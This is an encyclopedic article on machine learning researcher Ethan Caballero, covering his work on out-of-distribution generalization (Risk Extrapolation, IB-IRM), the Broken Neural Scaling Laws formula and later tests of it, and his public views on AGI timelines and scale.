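# Ethan Caballero: research on generalization and neural scaling laws, and public views on AI

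## Study at Mila and research on generalization, 2015 to 2021

Ethan Caballero is a machine learning researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. He studies how well one can predict a neural network's behaviour under untested conditions. His papers up to 2021 mostly concern networks applied to data unlike their training data. Since then he has mainly studied how performance changes as networks get more parameters, data or computing power. He is best known for *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), written with Kshitij Gupta, Irina Rish and David Krueger, which gives a formula for extrapolating from smaller training runs to larger ones.

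### First projects and affiliations

dblp's *Ethan Caballero*, an entry in a bibliography of computer science, begins with *Skip-Thought Memory Networks*, a paper that Caballero posted in November 2015 as its only author. It deals with question answering. A memory network stores the sentences of a short text as vectors and learns which of them to consult for a given question. The networks of the time struggled with questions about relations among several entities (who gave what to whom), which make up one task in bAbI, a set of simple reading exercises from Facebook. Caballero proposed adding Skip-Thought vectors to an existing memory network. These are sentence representations from a model that learns to predict the neighbouring sentences, and he chose them because earlier work had found that they capture such relations well.

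dblp has no further paper by him until 2020, but a dataset falls in the gap. Description2Code (2016) is a collection of a few thousand competitive programming problems with solutions in Python and C++, meant for training models that turn a description of a problem into a program. DeepMind's paper on its program-writing system AlphaCode, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), credits the dataset to "E. Caballero, OpenAI, and I. Sutskever", with the date August 2016. Ilya Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI; the credit leaves open who did what.

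DeepMind's AlphaCode team built its dataset by combining Description2Code with a larger collection that Puri and colleagues released in 2021 and with problems from the contest site Codeforces. The team thanked Caballero for permission to use Description2Code. AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median Codeforces competitor. *TACO* (2023), a later dataset of programming problems, also includes Description2Code. Caballero's own attempt at the task is in a code repository that Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates to September 2017. The repository is described as a "first attempt at description2code from 2016", and its tags include sequence-to-sequence models and policy gradients, a reinforcement learning technique.

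Rish has written that she has been Caballero's primary supervisor since 2020, and Krueger calls himself co-supervisor of the PhD. In spring 2022, the host of The Inside View podcast introduced Caballero as a master's student at Mila in the episode *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*. By November of that year he was a PhD student. Papers from 2020 and 2021 list his affiliations as Mila and the Université de Montréal. The 2022 scaling paper lists Mila and McGill University, and *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists Mila and the Université de Montréal again.

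### Risk, distribution shift and power laws

A model's risk is its average error on one set of data. Researchers usually compute it separately for each domain, meaning a body of data with a common origin, such as the scans from one hospital. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In the standard example, an image classifier trained on photographs of cows mostly on grass fails on a cow at the beach because it relies on the green background. The background is a spurious feature, meaning one that is correlated with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means performing well despite such a shift.

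In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays fixed, as when a new test set contains more rare animals. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. Real data often combine the two, and a method that handles one may not help with the other.

Caballero's work on scale rests on the power law, a relation of the form y = b·x^(−c). Taking logarithms gives log y = log b − c·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −c on a chart with two logarithmic axes. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, for example, each hundredfold increase in x cuts the error tenfold, from 0.1 at x = 100 to 0.01 at x = 10,000. If the line holds, researchers can measure the errors of small networks and extend the line to predict the error of a large one.

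It matters whether error is measured on upstream or downstream tasks. Upstream performance is performance on the pretraining data, which Caballero described to The Inside View as "your literal loss function that you're optimizing". Downstream performance is performance on anything else that people care about. For the language model GPT-3, the upstream task was predicting the next word, and the downstream tasks were a long list of benchmarks. Caballero complained in 2022 that most people could predict only upstream performance, which few people value for its own sake.

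### Risk Extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) addresses distribution shift. Krueger is the first author and Caballero the second, followed by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Amy Zhang, Jonathan Binas, Dinghuai Zhang, Rémi Le Priol and Aaron Courville. Mila lists the paper as an oral presentation at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the examples from all training domains and minimizes the average error. Nothing in that objective discourages a model from using a spurious feature that helps on average. The idea of Risk Extrapolation, or REx, is that such a feature usually leaves a trace: its usefulness differs from one training domain to the next, so a model that relies on it has unequal risks. The simpler version of the method, V-REx, therefore adds a penalty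 on the inequality. For m training domains with risks R₁ to Rₘ it minimizes

R₁ + … + Rₘ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

where Var is the variance and the experimenter chooses β. At β = 0 only the sum of the risks counts, as in ordinary training. As β grows, equality counts for more.

In a hypothetical example with two domains, model A has risks of 0.10 and 0.50, which sum to 0.60 with a variance of 0.04. Model B has a risk of 0.35 in both domains, for a sum of 0.70 and a variance of zero. Ordinary training selects A because its sum is lower. V-REx scores A at 0.60 + 0.04β and B at 0.70, so it selects B once β exceeds 2.5. Choosing B over A raises the risk in the first domain from 0.10 to 0.35 and lowers it in the second by a smaller amount, from 0.50 to 0.35.

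Model B does better, however, on a third domain that lies further out in the same direction. Risk is linear in the distribution of the data, so if the third domain lies as far beyond the second as the second lies beyond the first, model A's risk there is 2 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.90, while model B's stays at 0.35. REx is named for this extrapolation. An older technique, group distributionally robust optimization, protects only against mixtures of the training domains, and the worst such mixture is the worst single domain. The minimax version of REx also allows negative weights, so it covers points outside the training range. A negative weight can imply a negative probability for some inputs, so an extrapolated domain may not correspond to any data that could exist. REx also has to assume that test shifts will resemble the training shifts, only larger.

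Krueger and colleagues also prove that, in a linear causal model, a predictor whose risks are equal across three distinct interventions on each input variable must use the true causal coefficients. Any other predictor has equal risks only if every intervention satisfies the same quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so three distinct interventions cannot all satisfy it.

The natural comparison was Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues had introduced in 2019. IRM looks for an internal representation of the data for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. They also introduced the main test, Colored MNIST, in which a model must classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Each digit is red or green. A green digit is labelled high with probability 80% in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10%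 in the test domain, so a model that relies on colour does badly there. Because the labels contain noise, even a model that identifies every digit correctly by its shape gets only 75% accuracy.

V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, IRM 66.9% and ordinary training 17.1%. A model trained on grey digits, with no colour to exploit, got 73.0%. On the original task, the gap between V-REx and IRM is within the spread of the runs. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the main figures come from tuning on the test set, which is impossible when the test domain is unknown.

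V-REx outperforms IRM when there is also covariate shift. The team built three variants of the task, varying the balance of classes, of particular digits or of shades of colour between the domains, and V-REx did significantly better than IRM in each. To check whether poor tuning explained IRM's results, they tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. With strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance. V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three variants, so most of its settings failed too. REx also beat both IRM and ordinary training on two simulated control tasks, a walker and a spinning finger, to which the team had added spurious features.

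V-REx works poorly when some domains are noisier than others. If one domain is intrinsically harder than another, a model can equalize the risks only by doing worse than necessary on the easier one. V-REx cannot distinguish a domain that the model has not yet learned from one that no model could learn. On synthetic tasks with uneven noise, it did poorly while IRM succeeded.

### Invariance and the information bottleneck

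By 2020, IRM had worked on some versions of the coloured digits but had done no better than ordinary training on others. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Kartik Ahuja is the first author, and a note on the title page marks Caballero and Dinghuai Zhang as equal contributors. The other authors are Jean-Christophe Gagnon-Audet, Yoshua Bengio, Ioannis Mitliagkas and Rish. The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2021.

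For linear classification, invariance fails when the invariant features, those whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, contain all the information about the label in the input, even though one would expect this case to be easy. Most data labelled by people is like this. For example, a person who labels a picture "cow" looks at the animal, and the grass adds no information about the label.

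Suppose, for example, that an invariant feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label always equals it. A spurious feature, also 0 or 1, agrees with the invariant one most of the time, but how often varies by domain. A classifier adds the invariant feature to half the spurious feature and answers 1 if the total is at least 0.75, and 0 otherwise. The four possible inputs give totals of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the classifier is always right. Because it has zero error in every training domain, it is optimal in all of them, which is the condition IRM imposes, even though it uses the spurious feature. If that feature is −1 in a new domain, an input whose invariant feature is 1 gets a total of 0.5 and the wrong answer. More training domains of the same kind do not help, because the classifier is perfect in those too.

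Ahuja and colleagues prove that, given enough training domains, IRM can succeed in linear regression however far the features move at test time. In linear classification, no algorithm can guarantee success if the invariant features may leave the range they had in training. When a gap separates the two classes, many boundaries fit through it, and the training data don't determine which is correct. Even if the invariant features stay in range, ordinary training and IRM both fail once the spurious features leave their training range.

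The fix uses the information bottleneck, an older principle of learning the most compressed representation that still predicts the label. Entropy measures the compression. Suppose the two features in the example agree 90% of the time. A representation that keeps both has an entropy of about 1.02 (in natural units), and one that keeps only the invariant feature has 0.69. The spurious feature alone also has 0.69, but predicting from it produces errors. The lowest-entropy representation with zero error therefore leaves out the spurious feature.

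Compression cannot replace invariance. Suppose the label depends on two features with some noise, while a spurious feature copies the label with less noise. The spurious feature is then both simpler and more accurate in training, so compression favours it. Only the invariance requirement rules it out, because the copy's accuracy varies between domains. The combined method, IB-IRM, therefore adds both an invariance penalty and a compression penalty to the risk. The compression penalty uses the variance of the model's output instead of entropy, which is hard to minimize directly.

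The experiments compare ordinary training and IRM, each with and without the bottleneck. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test | Ordinary training | With bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape determines the label | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
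| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The results on both digit tasks match the theory's predictions. When shape determines the label, the whole gain comes from the bottleneck. When the labels are noisy, the bottleneck alone does no better than guessing, and the improvement comes from invariance. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining the two because in practice people seldom know which case applies. The two photographic tasks support that advice less well, since the bottleneck without IRM did best on them. The difference was larger on a synthetic classification task with six training domains, where the bottleneck alone had an error of 0.02 and the combination had an error of 0.43. For COCO, Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would close the gap. They also acknowledge that their theory covers only linear models and that IB-IRM inherits the known faults of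 the IRM penalty.

Between these two projects, Caballero was fifth of eight authors on *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020), a study of ordinary generalization, from training data to new data of the same kind. It tested 24 measures that supposedly indicate which of two trained networks will generalize better, on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Some measures did well on average, but every measure did no better than chance in its worst experimental setting.

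### Later benchmarks

REx and IB-IRM both did best on tasks whose designers had planted a spurious feature. The REx paper contained an early warning that they might not do as well on ordinary images. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had released DomainBed, a test suite that trains every method under the same rules and, in its standard mode, chooses settings without looking at the test domain. They found that no method reliably beat ordinary training. When Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on four of the suite's datasets, the largest difference from ordinary training was 0.8 points. On Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 52.1 and ordinary training 52.0. DomainBed averages over which domain it holds out, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier 68.7, but V-REx no longer had its fifty-point lead over ordinary training.

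The DomainBed accuracies below come from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), except those for IB-IRM, which come from *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025).

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 |
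| V-REx | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 61.9 |
| IB-IRM | 77.7 | 85.8 | 70.9 | 43.4 | 35.1 | 62.6 |

V-REx's deficit comes entirely from DomainNet. On the other four datasets, V-REx and ordinary training are within a point of each other. Choosing settings using the test domain puts V-REx half a point ahead on VLCS and PACS, a small gain from information that a real user would not have. IB-IRM gains more than four points on OfficeHome but loses nearly three on Terra Incognita, where it had beaten ordinary training in its own paper under a different protocol. According to *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, a strong bottleneck can substantially hurt performance when the training images are rich (photographs, paintings, cartoons) and the test images are bare sketches. Compression may discard the features that a sketch still shows.

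The coloured-digit results have held up. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) adds a REx-style variance penalty to IRM and reports 68.1% on Colored MNIST, against 64.7% for plain IRM and 30.9% for ordinary training. On PACS and VLCS, the same methods score within about one percentage point of ordinary training. The likeliest explanation is that these penalties work when the training domains differ in how reliable a particular shortcut is, and that the change from photographs to sketches is mostly of a different kind.

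Researchers still treat the strength of ordinary training as unexplained. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls it "a persistent puzzle" and cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent specialized methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) starts from the same finding and tests models that combine several types of input. V-REx and IRM still serve as baselines. In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), they score 84.9 and 83.5 on PACS, compared with 85.5 for ordinary training and 86.5 for Arith, a 2025 method.

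Large pretrained models have since made the benchmarks harder to interpret. CLIP, for example, learned from a very large collection of captioned images, so its training data may already include the kinds of sketches, cartoons and paintings that a benchmark holds out for testing. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that this leakage compromises the usual tests, and that forcing such a model to treat all domains alike can make it forget useful things it learned in pretraining.

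## Broken Neural Scaling Laws, 2021 to 2023

### The turn to scaling

Caballero told The Inside View that he learned of scaling laws in 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They found that error falls as a power law of the amount of training data in language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Caballero heard the deep learning researcher Ian Goodfellow praise the paper in a talk, but put it "on the back burner" and stayed neutral for about two years. In 2019 Aran Komatsuzaki, another machine learning researcher, persuaded him that scaling would take over the field. Caballero credits their conversations with giving him a small head start before OpenAI's paper on scaling laws for language models made the subject popular early in 2020.

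His first paper on scaling was again about how networks perform on unfamiliar data. *Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers* (2021) lists Gabriele Prato as first author and Caballero and Simon Guiroy as equal contributors, along with Rish and Sarath Chandar. The team trained five types of image classifier on ten datasets, from aircraft and fungi to handwritten characters, using between 6.25% and 100% of each dataset. They then tested whether each network could sort images into five new classes, given only one or five labelled examples of each class. In one version of the test, they retrained the network's last layer on those examples. In two others, they compared the network's internal representation of a new image with its representations of the examples.

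Few-shot error usually fell as a power law of the training set size N, down to a floor. For a ResNet18 network trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and tested with one example per class, the fitted error in percent is 39.95 + (N/818,000)^(−0.82). At a million images, the formula gives 40.8%, less than a percentage point above the floor. Few-shot performance levelled off sooner than performance on the training classes, so improving it further through data alone would take much more data.

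Some of the transfer results surprised the team. Training on more pictures of fungi made a network better at telling aircraft apart. More natural images helped with recognizing handwritten characters, but more character images did little for natural images. Training on more traffic signs did not help on average. Adding classes while holding the number of images fixed helped only up to a point, about 200 classes on ImageNet. Each power-law fit has three constants and at most five points, so a close fit is only weak evidence for a power law.

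### Curves that a power law cannot follow

In the spring of 2022, Caballero was looking for a formula that would also predict downstream performance. He told The Inside View that he did not believe Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which he read as claiming that downstream performance is unpredictable. That October, he and his co-authors posted *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, which they were still revising in July 2023.

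Caballero and colleagues compare their formula with four earlier ones, which they call M1 to M4. With the letters made uniform, these are:

| Name | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = b·x^(−c) | the plain power law |
| M2 | y = a + b·x^(−c) | a floor, a, that no amount of scaling removes |
| M3 | y = a + b·(x + d)^(−c) | a flat stretch at small scales, before improvement starts |
| M4 | (y − a)/(e − y)^k = b·x^(−c) | a starting level, e, equal to random guessing |

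None of the four forms, M1 to M4, can produce a curve that falls, rises and falls again. Real curves sometimes follow this pattern, called double descent, in which error temporarily rises as the network grows. M1 to M3 cannot produce it because their first derivatives never change sign. M4 cannot because it gives scale (x) as a function of error (y), so each level of error occurs at only one scale, whereas a curve that turns back passes through the same level more than once.

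M1 to M3 also lack inflection points, where a curve switches from bending one way to bending the other, on linear axes. An S-shaped error curve, which stays near chance, drops suddenly and then flattens, has such a point in the middle of the drop. M3 can look bent on logarithmic axes, but on linear axes it always falls most steeply at the start. M4 can produce the S-shape.

### The formula

A broken neural scaling law (BNSL) joins several power laws end to end:

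y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ), for i = 1 to n

Here y is the measure of performance and x is the quantity being scaled, such as parameters, data or compute. The number of breaks is n, and with n = 0 the formula reduces to M2. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the steepness of the first segment. Each break adds three constants: its position on the x-axis (dᵢ), the change in steepness there (cᵢ), and its width (fᵢ). The smaller fᵢ is, the sharper the bend. A curve with one break therefore has six constants to estimate, and a curve with two has nine.

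When x is far below dᵢ, the term (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ) is close to zero, so the factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When x is far above dᵢ, the 1 becomes negligible and the factor approaches another power law, (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ). Its exponent adds to the earlier ones, so the steepness is c₀ + c₁ after the first break, c₀ + c₁ + c₂ after the second, and so on.

With one break and a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.4, d₁ = 10,000 and f₁ = 0.1, the first segment alone would give y = 0.251 at x = 1,000,000. The break multiplies this by 100^(−0.4), or 0.158, so y is about 0.040. Extrapolating from the first segment would therefore predict an error about six times the actual one. A negative cᵢ can make the curve rise. With c₀ = 0.3, c₁ = −0.5 and c₂ = 0.6, the steepness in the three segments is 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, so the curve falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

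The functional form predates the 2022 paper. Astrophysicists routinely use smoothly broken power laws, for example to describe the energies of cosmic-ray electrons, and Caballero and colleagues name this as their inspiration. Danny Hernandez and colleagues had also written down something close to a one-break version in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) by combining two other laws, but they applied it only to model size and did not fit it to data. The 2022 paper extended the form to any number of breaks and tested it on a very wide range of tasks.

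### Tests on held-out points

The main tests use a benchmark from Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin, Behnam Neyshabur and Xiaohua Zhai, who had proposed M4. For each curve, Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL to the smaller scales and checked its predictions at larger ones. They searched a coarse grid of constants for a good starting point, then refined it by least squares on the logarithm of the error. To choose the number of breaks, n, they recommend setting aside the largest-scale fitting points and seeing which n predicts them best. The results for M1 to M4 came from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues.

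The vision part has 72 curves, one for each combination of six networks, four image datasets, and 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class. BNSL extrapolated best on 50 of them (69.44%), and M4 came next with 10 (13.89%). The language part has 20 curves, covering language modelling, translation and tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests. BNSL extrapolated best on 15 of these (75%), and no other formula was best on more than two (10%).

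The error measure is root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE), where 0.01 means that predictions are typically off by about 1%. For a large residual network on ImageNet with 10 examples per class, BNSL had an RMSLE of 0.0067, against 0.031 for M4 and 0.127 for the plain power law. BNSL did much worse on Caltech101, a set of pictures of everyday objects, where another formula beat it on half of the 18 curves. For one network, BNSL had an RMSLE of 0.193, against 0.083 for the plain power law. After looking at the plots, the team attributed the poor results to fitting points that stopped near or before a break and were too few to tell a break from noise.

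The appendix extends the same kind of test to robotics, game-playing, molecules and many other areas, using data from published papers. In the longest extrapolation, BNSL predicted GPT-4's performance on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with less than a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, though that test has only one held-out point. For GPT-3, seven model sizes were enough to predict the eighth on selected tasks, but on many others the results varied too much from run to run to allow a good prediction.

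The team used published results on translation networks to test double descent. One of these curves needed two breaks, and BNSL fit it and predicted the held-out points. They ran their own experiment for the S-shape, training a very small transformer to add four-digit numbers. They averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size, and the fitted curve correctly predicted the error on larger datasets.

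### Predicting the next break

The addition experiment also showed the method's main limit. The break comes at about 415 training examples, but the extrapolation worked only when the fit included datasets of at least 720. To test whether noise was the cause, Caballero and colleagues replaced the measurements with exact values from the fitted formula, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. They still needed points up to about 415, almost at the break. They conclude that a sufficiently sharp break limits prediction no matter how many runs are averaged, and that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

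Soon after the paper appeared, a critic objected that the formula describes regimes someone has already measured but cannot predict the next one. Caballero replied that this depends on the width of the break. A sharp break has no early effect on the curve, but a wide one affects it long before the break's centre. A fit can therefore in principle locate a wide break early, though this may require a very large number of training runs.

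The worked example supports his claim. The table shows how much the break at 10,000 already lowers the curve at smaller scales.

| x | Wide break (f₁ = 1) | Sharp break (f₁ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 0.0000000004% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 24% | 2.7% |

No experiment could detect the sharp break at x = 1,000. Even the wide one is harder to detect than a 3.7% difference would be if the first segment's true slope were known. A researcher has to estimate that slope from the same points, and a slightly steeper estimate would absorb much of the difference. Averaging a thousand runs can solve this problem for a network that trains in under two hours, but nobody can afford to do that for a large language model. The critic is therefore right about sharp breaks, and in practice about many wide ones too.

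"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" makes claims about "emergent" abilities, a term other researchers use for abilities that appear suddenly with scale. Caballero and colleagues call any curve with at least one break emergent, which includes nearly every curve they plot. Predicting such curves from points on both sides of the break is easier than predicting a sudden jump in advance.

Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, asked on the AI Alignment Forum page *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies* whether the method amounts to finding the last straight stretch on a logarithmic plot and extending it. He acknowledged that this description leaves out slow bends that are still under way, and he worried that real data are often too noisy to extend a line from the last few points. For sharp breaks, his description largely matches the paper, which notes that points before such a break are often useless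 and recommends discarding them in those cases. One exception is an experiment on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Only one of the points used for fitting lay beyond the last break, yet the prediction was accurate. Since a single point cannot determine a slope, the prediction must have drawn on the earlier points.

A more general worry is overfitting, since a curve with enough segments can match any smooth function. Caballero and his coauthors concede this, but reply that flexibility does not guarantee good extrapolation, that BNSL extrapolates well to held-out data, and that it usually needs few breaks. Performance on held-out data is the right kind of evidence, and the benchmark provides a good deal of it. This evidence supports the formula as a forecasting tool more than it supports the team's further suggestion that broken power laws may be the "true" form of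 neural scaling.

### Independent tests

Other groups have since refitted BNSL, with less favourable results. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, compared it with M1 to M4 and with a neural network they had trained on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. The table shows the average RMSLE.

| Curves | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | BNSL | Neural network |
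|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 0.1046 | 0.0823 | 0.0615 | 0.0415 | 0.0406 | 0.0280 |
| Language (44) | 0.0593 | 0.0367 | 0.0367 | 0.0249 | 0.0223 | 0.0194 |
| ColPret, large language models (192) | 0.0732 | 0.0545 | 0.0837 | 0.0410 | 0.0998 | 0.0271 |
| Double descent (16) | 0.1140 | 0.1140 | 0.1333 | 0.0910 | 0.0468 | 0.0335 |

BNSL has half the error of the next-best formula on double descent, the case it was built for. It is about level with M4 on the 72 image curves, where it clearly outperformed the other formulas in 2022, and it performs worst of all the formulas on ColPret.

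The difference on the shared curves comes from BNSL's results. M4's average on ImageNet is 0.0158 in both papers, but BNSL's rises from 0.0059 in the original table to 0.0121 in the new one. On the BIG-Bench tasks, M4's average is again unchanged, while BNSL's rises from 0.0068 to 0.0164. The most likely reason is that six or more constants are hard to fit, so the result depends on who does the fitting and how. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) offers some support for this. It uses a one-break BNSL to measure when a language model's loss starts to fall more slowly, and getting stable fits required fixing a at zero and replacing the original grid search.

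Lee and colleagues point out two further weaknesses of BNSL. It gives a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty, and if the last observed segment is rising, it predicts that the curve will rise forever, although in practice such curves nearly always turn down again. The idea of breaks still helped them, since adding random breaks to the artificial training curves cut their network's error from 0.038 to 0.032 on image classification and from 0.071 to 0.051 on double descent.

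A test from October 2026 is closer to how a laboratory would use the formula. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), including Chandar, Caballero's co-author on the few-shot paper, trained networks that predict how a scene will change as a robot moves. They fitted several formulas to models of up to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. BNSL with one break was clearly more accurate than M2, the usual formula, but less accurate than a simpler "second-order" power law. On data from a real robot, M2 was off by 0.0020, BNSL by 0.0010 and the second-order law by 0.0006. In simulation the figures were 0.0037, 0.0018 and 0.0014. The second-order law has four constants, and its slope changes steadily with compute instead of at a particular point. BNSL was also more accurate than its many-variable extension from 2026.

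BNSL performs worst when researchers apply a fitted curve to different models. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, predicted language models' accuracy on 66 tasks from their average loss. BNSL beat a standard S-shaped curve on only four of the ten benchmarks with separate figures. It was the most accurate method on one of the ten, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, and the paper's own neural predictor was best on the other nine. BNSL's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on a new run of a familiar model. Applying a curve to different models is harder than the task in the 2022 paper, which extends each curve from its own earlier points.

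The broken power law has described data well in at least one new field. Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, trained networks to predict how metals respond to light, using up to 160,000 computed examples. A smoothly broken power law fitted the effect of dataset size better than a simple one, even after a penalty for its extra constants. The exponent rose from about 0.15–0.18 to 0.38–0.42 at a break somewhere between 27,000 and 52,000 examples. At the lowest of these exponents, doubling the data cuts the error by about 10%, and at the highest by about 25%. A group that had stopped at 20,000 examples would have badly underestimated the value of collecting more. However, versions of the networks with about a million parameters followed a simple power law, and only larger versions showed the break. Großmann and colleagues fitted the curve to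 all their points, so their result does not test extrapolation.

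## Public statements on timelines, alignment and scale since 2022

### Where he speaks

Caballero has given his views on AI mostly in conversation. He posts on X as @ethanCaballero and has posted on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies open language models. His longest public statements are two interviews with The Inside View, one from spring 2022 and one from that November about BNSL.

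On LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, he mostly answers questions by pointing people to the BNSL paper. He says flatly that sigmoids, or S-shaped curves, do not extrapolate neural network performance accurately and that people should use BNSL instead. The later comparison by Hu and colleagues was less favourable to BNSL. In another comment, he asked whether ARC, an organization that had tested a model for dangerous abilities, had tried plotting autonomous replication against training compute, because he wanted to see the whole curve and testing one model gives only a single point.

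He also helped organize the first Neural Scaling Laws Workshop and spoke at it. The CERC in Autonomous AI Lab, which Rish leads, runs the series, which began in October 2021 according to the lab's *The 6th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2023). At a retreat in Mont-Tremblant, Caballero and Rish gave the opening talk, "Scaling Laws, Foundation Models and Path to AGI". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder who had worked on OpenAI's scaling laws, spoke the next day. *The 4th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) had the subtitle "Towards Maximally Beneficial AGI", a phrase Caballero also uses. The series reached its eighth edition in December 2025.

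Jordi Armengol-Estapé, an intern at Mila who had become interested in scaling laws through Caballero, made the first "scale is all you need" shirt and sent Caballero a picture, which Caballero posted. Rish then had more made and sold them to raise money for scaling research. Caballero joked that T-shirts were the ultimate funding model for supercomputers. He also said that Anthropic had bought more than ten, but according to a correction in the transcript, they were a gift and had not yet been sent.

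His manner has caused some dispute. On X he joked that the family office of the philosopher Derek Parfit was offering $1 billion to anyone who could "break" BNSL, and one LessWrong commenter took this as a sign of a crackpot. A former EleutherAI moderator wrote that Caballero had a habit of making "misleading, sensationalized, and outright false statements" on the Discord server, and that moderators had deleted his posts and given him timeouts. Krueger replied that Caballero has "an unusual communication style" but that the work is legitimate. Rish said she appreciated his provocative humour, called the paper "100% serious" and added that she had promised to double the prize.

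### A median of 2040

Caballero defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the spring 2022 interview, he gave 2040 as his median date for AGI and a 10% chance that it would arrive by about 2035. The host also asked for a 90% date, but Caballero did not give one.

These two figures imply an unusual distribution, with 10% of the probability in the 13 years to 2035 and 40% in the five years after that. The average chance per year therefore jumps from under 1% to 8%. That makes sense if, as Caballero thought, the date depends mostly on compute, because AGI would then be very unlikely until the hardware is good enough and fairly likely soon afterwards.

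He expected the hardware to take that long because of video. The host had just listed a week of striking releases, including PaLM, a Google language model that could explain jokes. Caballero was less impressed by these because he thought networks improve much more slowly with scale on video than on text. He agreed with the host that a system that could talk perfectly but not do robotics would not be AGI. YouTube was the obvious source of training data because it is very large and diverse, with both first-person and third-person footage. One way to use it is contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar internal representations to frames that are close together in time. The network can then learn tasks such as controlling a robot from far fewer examples.

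DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, then only weeks old, strengthened the case for video. By Caballero's recollection, OpenAI's 2020 scaling law called for a model a million times larger and a thousand times as much data when compute grew a billionfold. The Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a billionfold increase would now mean about 32,000 times as much of each. Developers would need about 32 times as much data as under the older law.

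As a result, text would run out sooner. After asking Kaplan, Caballero estimated that the best-placed organization could collect between 500 billion and 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with the 300 billion used for GPT-3. If GPT-3's model and data are scaled up by the same factor, 10 trillion tokens would allow about 1,100 times GPT-3's compute, and 500 billion would allow less than three times. For YouTube, compute would run out before data.

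The host thought that progress in coding might bring AGI much sooner, because better coding models would make engineers more productive and so speed up everything else. Caballero accepted that things could go "really fast" if those engineers made faster hardware, but still said, "It may be 10 years, but not five years." Dan Hendrycks, who had built a well-known mathematics benchmark, had found that performance in mathematics improved unusually slowly with scale. Earlier that year, however, Caballero had been surprised when DeepMind announced AlphaCode on the same day that OpenAI announced a system that could prove some olympiad problems. He concluded that mathematics would be easier than he had thought, though not easy.

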